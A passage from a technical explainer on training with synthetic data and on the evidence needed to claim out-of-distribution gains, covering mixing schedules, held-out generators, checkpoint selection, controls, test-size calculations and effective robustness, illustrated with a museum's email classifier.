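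This is good evidence that training rarely ends up near the worst case, but weaker evidence that a synthetic test can identify the better of two good models. The 90 networks probably differed a lot in ability, which makes a high r² easier to get than among similar networks. A straight line also doesn't mean the errors are equal, since every network could be 40 points worse on real pictures and the fit could still be perfect.

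Because the generated and real pictures seem to overlap so little, the researchers attribute the relationship to the networks' inductive biases. They do not explain why these biases make typical results so much better than the worst case.

The finding seems to contradict the benchmark of Adamkiewicz and colleagues, in which the generators' own tests ranked them almost backwards. Qwen-Image appears in both experiments, with the closest fit between synthetic and real error in one and the worst student on real photographs in the other. But the experiments varied different things. The 90 networks all learned from the same pictures and took the same test, so a higher score meant a better network. In the benchmark, the network stayed the same and the generator changed, which changed the test as well, and the generators with the narrowest range of pictures set the easiest tests. (The prompts also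 differed, since the 90 networks learned from pictures made with detailed captions and the benchmark's main results used only category names.)

A synthetic test can therefore rank models trained on the same dataset but fail to rank datasets. A developer could reasonably use it to choose between two architectures, but not between two generators or two prompts. Neither experiment varied the number of training pictures, so they don't show whether a student whose synthetic test score rises with more training data is also improving on real data.

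### Adding synthetic data to real data

Most developers have some real data, and theory can also describe what happens when they mix it with synthetic data. Kua and Song studied image generators that had learned only from the classifier's own training images. Their bound on the excess error includes a cost and a benefit. If a team adds α synthetic images per real one, the cost is

(2α / (1 + α)) × the total variation distance

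and the benefit comes from having a larger training set. With N real images, the benefit is at most of the order of 1/√N, which is about 0.4 percentage points for 50,000 images. For the bound to improve, the total variation distance must be smaller still, and few generators are likely to be that good.

The generated images often helped anyway, so the bound is too pessimistic to predict gains. Kua and Song use it only to explain trends across six datasets, four generators and four types of classifier. On five of the datasets, generators with a larger measured gap tended to help less. Adding data can't improve a classifier by more than its excess error, so a classifier close to the best of its kind has little to gain. On the two datasets of everyday objects, the most accurate type of classifier gained the least. Simple alterations of the real images, such as crops and flips, achieved most of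 the largest gains with the same number of training steps and no generator.

Amin, Bie and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Synthetic Data*, consider a learner that can't tell which examples are synthetic, as when a developer collects web text partly written by earlier models. In each round, the learner receives new examples, of which a share α are labelled by the previous round's model and the rest are labelled correctly. The learner then picks the model that makes the fewest errors on all the data so far, which is the standard method in learning theory (empirical risk minimisation). With only correct labels, this method gets arbitrarily close to the truth as data accumulates. Amin and colleagues prove that when α is more than half, it can stop getting closer.

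Their example has a rare input that makes up 1/n of the data, where n is the number of examples per round. With n = 1,000, the first round misses this input about 37% of the time, and the model has to guess its label. If it guesses wrong, each later example of the input has the wrong label with probability α and the right one otherwise. The model keeps its mistake for as long as the wrong labels outnumber the right ones. The number of wrong labels minus the number of right ones is a random walk. When α is above one half, it drifts upwards and stays positive for ever with probability 2α − 1. With α = 0.6, a wrong guess therefore becomes permanent at least 20% of the time.

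The average error this causes is very small because the input is rare. But the error never goes away, and it would matter more on a test where that input is common. Gerstgrasser and colleagues found that keeping the original real data prevents model collapse. The learner in this example also keeps all its data, so keeping the data isn't always enough to correct a rare mistake.

The mistake is a limit of the method, not the data. Amin and colleagues describe an algorithm whose error falls to zero for any α below 1. When a label disagrees with the previous model's prediction, the label must be correct, so the algorithm collects these disagreements to find where the previous model was wrong. It needs to know α and ignores how much computation it needs, so it is more a proof that better methods exist than something a developer could use.

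A team that knows which of its data is synthetic can also choose when to use it. Li and Zou (2026), in *Learning with Synthetic Data via SGD in High-Dimensional Linear Regression*, compared two training schedules for a student that predicts a number from a weighted sum of its inputs. One shuffles real and synthetic examples together, and the other trains on all the synthetic examples before the real ones. The paper drops the assumption that both sources share a labelling rule. Their inputs have the same distribution, but the synthetic labels are systematically off.

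Suppose the student has to learn only the museum's daily fee, which is really 15 euros, and the generator always uses 12. If half the examples are synthetic and the team shuffles them, the student settles at 13.50 euros, however much data it sees. Li and Zou prove that, in general, the excess error of the shuffled schedule levels off at a value proportional to

p² × (the squared mismatch between the two sources)

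where p is the synthetic share. In the two-stage schedule, the student first settles near 12 euros and the real examples then pull it towards 15, so the error goes to zero as both datasets grow.

Because the formula squares the share of synthetic data, small shares do little harm. A 10% share adds 1% of the full squared mismatch, a 30% share adds 9%, and a 90% share adds 81%. The floor also matters only once a student has enough data to get near it. That may be one reason Kang and colleagues' language models did well on shuffled mixtures in which about a third of the text was generated.

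Synthetic pretraining isn't always better than using real data alone. For a student that learns a single number, Li and Zou give an exact condition. Synthetic pretraining helps if and only if

δ² + σ²/M < (w₀ − θ)²

Here θ is the true value, w₀ the student's starting value, δ the generator's systematic error, σ² the variance of the random noise in the synthetic labels and M the number of synthetic examples. Suppose the true value is 15 euros, the student starts at 10 euros, and the noise in the synthetic labels has a standard deviation of 20 euros. With δ = −3, the condition becomes 9 + 400/M < 25, so pretraining helps once there are more than 25 synthetic examples. A student that starts at 13 euros is closer to the true value than the generator is, so no amount of synthetic data will help it.

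Li and Zou saw similar patterns in small neural networks. They had a weak classifier relabel some of the training images in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. With shuffled data, the loss on real test images soon levelled off, at a higher value when more of the data was synthetic. With the two-stage schedule, the loss kept falling.

They also trained a small language model on up to 200 million tokens of generated text, then on up to 50 million tokens of Wikipedia articles. Text from a small generator with sensible settings improved the model's predictions of real text, and larger amounts helped more. When the same generator's randomness was set very high, its text made the model worse than one trained only on the real articles.

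## What evidence would establish an out-of-distribution gain?

Results on synthetic data alone can't guarantee results on real data, so a claim of an out-of-distribution gain needs experimental support. Some parts of a good experiment require a lot of resources, but others need only one more training run.

### Tests, from cheapest to most expensive

A developer can start with the test that takes the least effort and work up to the more demanding ones. The first test is to hold out whole seed documents, such as 350 of the AllSpark Team's 3,515, along with every question written from them. This removes a tenth of the seeds from training and requires a search for near-duplicates, since two museums may publish almost the same handbook.

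The next step is to hold out a whole generator from training. In *GenSyn10*, Khan, Anwar and Hassan (2026) trained 17 image classifiers to tell real photographs from pictures generated by FLUX.2, HunyuanImage 3.0 and Qwen-Image, then tested them on pictures from Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large. The prompts, resolution and processing stayed the same, so only the generator changed. The classifiers were 97% to 99.9% accurate on the training generators and 79% to 96% accurate on the new one.

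The real photographs were the same in both tests, so the whole drop came from the generated pictures. The worst classifier detected 95% of the pictures from familiar generators but only 58% of those from the new one. Its AUROC on the new test was still 0.999, so only its threshold was wrong, as with the BankBot classifier. This is a good reason to report AUROC alongside accuracy.

A single held-out generator may not be typical. Khan and colleagues kept Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large out of training partly because its pictures were lower quality. Holding out each of the four generators in turn would be more convincing, but would take four times as many training runs.

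Benchmarks built by others take little work to run, but their results can mislead. Developers can choose training data to match the benchmark, and a pretrained student may have already seen the questions. Fixing the training set before anyone looks at the benchmark deals with the first problem, and using only recent test items helps with the second. *Beyond Synthetic Benchmarks* (Rahman, Khatoonabadi and Shihab, 2025) tested seven language models on 200 Python classes (bundles of related functions) from software projects created after March 2025, which the models could not have seen, and on another 200 from older projects. The models did about equally well on both sets, so memorisation probably explained little of their scores.

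The same models solved 84% to 89% of the tasks on an earlier hand-written benchmark, but only 25% to 34% of the real classes. The real classes may simply be harder, since they depend more on surrounding code. Still, a test written by independent experts can be far from real use. The final test in the design should therefore use real cases, even though people usually have to collect and mark them.

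### Choosing a checkpoint without the final test

Developers save many versions of a student during training and keep the best one. If they use the final test to choose, the score comes out too high. Suppose ten checkpoints are equally good and their errors are independent. The best of them will score about 1.5 standard errors above its true level, which on a test the size of CL-bench is about 1.5 percentage points. (Real checkpoints resemble each other, so the bias is usually smaller.)

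Researchers in domain generalisation, who train models on several kinds of data and test them on a new kind, faced this problem years ago. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, argued that a training method is incomplete without a rule for choosing among the models it produces. They compared methods under consistent rules on seven datasets and found that carefully run ordinary training did as well as the specialised methods. *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026) attributes most of the earlier gains to inconsistent evaluation.

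The museum could choose a checkpoint using 300 of last year's emails and test it on this year's, which would require 300 more marked emails. If the museum wants to claim that the student copes with changes nobody planned for, the emails used for choosing should also come from different borrowers than the test emails. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2023) argues that the usual definition of an unseen test ignores pretraining, during which a student may already have learned about the "unseen" kind of data.

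### Controls

| Control | Explanation it tests | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|
| The student before training | It could already do the task | One evaluation |
| The same number of real examples | Ordinary data would have helped as much | People write or label the examples |
| The same seed material without rewriting | Reading the documents was enough | One training run |
| The same number of optimiser steps | The student only needed more training | One training run |
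| Several training seeds | Luck in the starting point or the order of examples | Three to five times the training compute |

The control that uses real examples takes the most work, but it doesn't have to cover the whole dataset. Museum staff could write 500 questions, and the team could compare them with 500 generated ones. If the generator's training data is public, searching it for relevant real examples, as Geng and colleagues did with images, takes even less work.

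The number of optimiser steps can change the conclusion. *Synthetic Data for Veterinary EHR De-identification* (2026) describes models that find names and other personal details in vets' records. When every model trained for 4,000 steps, with five training seeds, a half-synthetic mixture did best. A 90% synthetic mixture did worse than real records alone, repeated to fill the same number of steps. The paper reports that the results were qualitatively different when the number of steps was not held fixed.

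### How many test items?

Suppose one student solves 24% of tasks and another solves 26%. If each student gets its own random set of tasks, the number of tasks per student is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / δ²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two scores and δ is the difference between them. The 1.96 keeps the risk of finding a difference that isn't there at 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real one. The result is 7.85 × 0.375 / 0.0004, or about 7,350 tasks per student, whereas CL-bench has 1,899 tasks.

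Both students normally take the same test, though, and then the number falls. As *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026) explains, tasks that both students solve or both fail carry no information about which student is better. If d is the share of tasks that exactly one of them solves,

n ≈ 7.85 × d / δ²

If success by one student were unrelated to success by the other, the students would disagree on about 37.5% of tasks (d), and the test would again need about 7,350 tasks (n). It would need about 3,900 if d were 20% and about 1,960 if d were 10%. CL-bench can therefore detect a two-point difference only between students that disagree on fewer than one task in ten, and students trained on different data may well disagree more often.

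The saving matters when people mark the replies. At two minutes per reply, the museum's staff would need 490 hours to mark replies to two separate sets of 7,350 emails. They would need about 130 hours for one shared set of 1,960 emails, with a reply from each student.

Small benchmarks can't distinguish systems that perform similarly, even with paired scores. *PolyRoute* (2026) describes a 322-item test on which the five best fine-tuned systems disagree only 3.6% of the time. Under the paper's stricter 1% limit on false alarms, the smallest detectable difference is 3.6 points, but the largest gap between those systems is 2.8 points.

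Tasks that share a document need a further correction. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, found that accounting for shared passages tripled the standard error on one reading-comprehension benchmark. When tasks come in groups of four, a correlation of 0.3 within each group nearly doubles the number of tasks needed. Sampling several answers per question makes smaller differences detectable. In one of Miller's worked examples, with 198 questions, sampling ten answers to each instead of one cut the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 points to 7.5.

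The usual way to put a confidence interval around a paired difference is the paired bootstrap. A researcher randomly samples tasks from the test with replacement, drawing as many as the test contains, and computes the difference between the two students' scores on that sample. After thousands of repeats, the middle 95% of the differences form a 95% confidence interval for the gain.

If tasks share documents, the researcher should draw whole documents rather than individual tasks. The interval reflects only the variation from the choice of tasks, so a claimed gain of a few points also needs several training seeds, as *PolyRoute* recommends. Evaluations often omit these corrections. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a 2026 study by Messing, which found that typical evaluations report standard errors 40% to 60% too small. Reporting half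 the true standard error makes a test look four times as large as it is.

Testing on many benchmarks also raises the risk of a false alarm. Even if a student hasn't changed, 20 independent tests with a 5% false-alarm rate will produce one "significant" change on average. Chandrahas (2026), in *evalci*, corrected for this in a published comparison of nine language models on 14,042 questions. Three of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking, each 0.8 to 1.3 points, could have been noise. Three is an upper limit, because only the total scores were public and Chandrahas couldn't pair the models' answers.

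### More accurate, or more robust?

Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, worked out how to tell a general improvement from a gain in robustness. They plotted each model's accuracy on the standard ImageNet test against its accuracy on a shifted one. On a stretched scale (the logarithm of the odds of being right), the 78 models with ordinary training lay almost exactly on a straight line. Effective robustness is a model's height above that line:

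ρ = acc₂ − β(acc₁)

acc₁ is the model's accuracy on the standard test, acc₂ its accuracy on the shifted test, and β(acc₁) the shifted accuracy that the line predicts. Taori and colleagues also defined relative robustness, which is the change in acc₂ that a particular intervention causes. A useful intervention should raise both.

Suppose the museum classifies emails by whether they report damage. Its standard test consists of real emails from schools, and its shifted test of emails from care homes, which have just started borrowing. It trains 20 ordinary classifiers on real school emails, fits the line, and then tries three recipes for adding generated emails. (In this invented case, the log-odds on the shifted test are always 1 lower than on the standard one.)

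| Student | Schools (%) | Care homes (%) | Line predicts (%) | Effective robustness | Relative robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before adding data | 70 | 46 | 46 | 0 | – |
| Recipe A | 80 | 60 | 60 | 0 | +14 |
| Recipe B | 75 | 60 | 52 | +8 | +14 |
| Recipe C | 60 | 42 | 36 | +6 | −4 |

Recipes A and B give the same score on the care homes' emails. Recipe A made the student better at classifying emails in general, and an ordinary classifier that scored 80% on the school emails would have done just as well on the care homes' emails. Recipe B taught the student something specific to the care homes' emails. Recipe C has positive effective robustness but is not worth using. The gap between the school and care home scores is a poor measure of robustness, because recipe A narrowed it from 24 points to 20 without improving effective robustness.

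All the models must take the same standard test, not one from their own generators like Adamkiewicz and colleagues' image students.

In *Accuracy on the Line*, John Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained classifiers on random subsets containing 1% to 80% of CIFAR-10. Accuracy changed a lot, but the classifiers stayed on one line relating in-distribution to out-of-distribution accuracy. A student trained on more data from the same source should therefore improve on many outside tests without becoming more robust, so a data-size curve that rises on an outside test doesn't show effective robustness.

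More diverse training data did raise models above the line. Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, tested five explanations for the unusual robustness of CLIP models and found that the more diverse training images explained nearly all of it, while the size of the training set did not. But more varied data doesn't guarantee a gain. Among the models Taori and colleagues tested that were trained on far more images than ImageNet contains, some gained one or two points of effective robustness on a new set of photographs, and one lost 0.23 points. If generated data behaves like real images, fixed-source synthesis would move a student along the line and source expansion might raise it above, but nobody has shown this for language models.

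### Where the line breaks

Recent evidence on generated images only partly supports a linear relationship between accuracy on familiar and new data. The 90 networks in *When Does Training on Synthetic Data Provably Work?* followed a line when they all trained on the same generated images. Khan and colleagues' classifiers roughly did too, as those that did better on familiar generators tended to do better on the new one (a rank correlation of about 0.7). But 14 of the 17 scored between 99.3% and 99.9% on the familiar generators and between 90% and 96% on the new one, which suggests that accuracy on a nearly saturated test is a poor predictor of accuracy on new data.

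Under some shifts, accuracy on familiar data has no clear linear relationship with accuracy on shifted data. Miller and colleagues trained models to find tumours in tissue images and tested them on images from a hospital not in the training data. Models with 95% accuracy on the training hospitals scored anywhere from about 50% (chance) to 95% on the new one.

Average accuracy can also hide a subset of the test on which the trend reverses. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, trained 1,800 classifiers on chest X-rays from four collections and tested them on a fifth. Across the whole test, the classifiers' accuracy on familiar X-rays and their accuracy on new ones had a correlation of 0.86. The researchers then searched for images on which this relation reversed, and found 55,000 (77% of the test)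 with a correlation of −0.60. Classifiers that were better overall did worse on patients with certain conditions, including disorders of the lining of the lungs.

A search for reversals will find some by chance, so the researchers confirmed this one on classifiers they hadn't used in the search, but not on new patients. Such subsets varied a lot in size, and in one collection of drawings the subset was only 6% of the test data.

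Wrong labels can also reverse the line. In *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024), the training data combined some wrong labels with a misleading clue, such as a colour that usually matched the answer. Models with higher accuracy on familiar data did worse on new data. On satellite images, the usual relation returned when the labels were clean or when training stopped before the models fitted the wrong ones. Generated data can contain both wrong labels and giveaway phrases, so a team using it should check how accuracy on familiar data relates to accuracy on new data for its own task.

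### What a training run can reveal about the data

Before running outside tests, a team can look for faults in the dataset itself. Lago, Ezquerro and Vilares (2026), in *Synthetic Data Characterization via Training Dynamics*, did this by recording, after every epoch, the probability the student gave to each example's label. Confidence is the average of these probabilities, variability is their standard deviation, and correctness is how often the student's top choice was the label.

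If the museum's classifier assigns probabilities of 0.2, 0.6, 0.8 and 0.8 to an email's correct label over four epochs, that email has a confidence of 0.6, a variability of about 0.24 and a correctness of three out of four. Examples with high variability are ambiguous, while those with low variability are easy if their confidence is high and hard if it is low.

Lago and colleagues compared such maps for human-written and generated data on four language tasks. For sentiment and emotion, most generated datasets were easier than the human one, and one generator wrote no hard emotion examples. For dependency parsing, which marks the grammatical links between words, the generated data had no easy examples. This was a sign of bad labels, since the researchers had already repaired about 28% of the generated links to get valid structures. A parser trained on the best generated set got 25% of links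 right, while one trained on human data got 93%. The maps therefore point to two faults in generated data, missing hard cases and unreliable labels. Changing the prompt had no consistent effect on the maps.

The maps were less useful for choosing examples. The researchers trained sentiment classifiers on the one-third of each dataset with the highest correctness and tested them on reviews from Yelp, a different source. Compared with training on the full dataset, this raised accuracy by 0.7 to 3.5 points for three generators and lowered it by 6.9 points for the fourth. The best result was 47.6%, while a classifier trained on the full human dataset, which was the same size as the generated ones, scored 57.1%.

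The method takes little extra work because the team trains the student anyway, but it needs some human-written examples for comparison. A good map also doesn't show that the student will generalise.

### Five common claims

"Worth N real examples" is a claim that two students are equally good, and failing to find a difference between them doesn't show that they are. A team has to set a margin and show that the difference lies within it. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) calculates that showing a compressed model to be within two points of the original typically takes about 1,855 test items. Showing this for two students that disagree on 20% of tasks would take about 4,300.

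| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| "Generalises to unseen data" | A statement of what was unseen (seeds, generator or whole pipeline), and a gain over the untrained student on a test others built or on real cases, with checkpoints chosen elsewhere |
| "No saturation" | A rise at the largest size that exceeds the noise from test items and training seeds, on an outside test, with training length tuned at every size |
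| "Worth N real examples" | Size curves for real and generated data with the same student and recipe, an equivalence test with a stated margin, and a range for N |
| "Data-efficient" | A higher score than a rival dataset at the same number of examples and optimiser steps, with the generator's compute reported |
| "Robust to shift" | A line fitted to ordinary models, a score above it on the shifted test, a higher shifted score than before, and separate results for subgroups |
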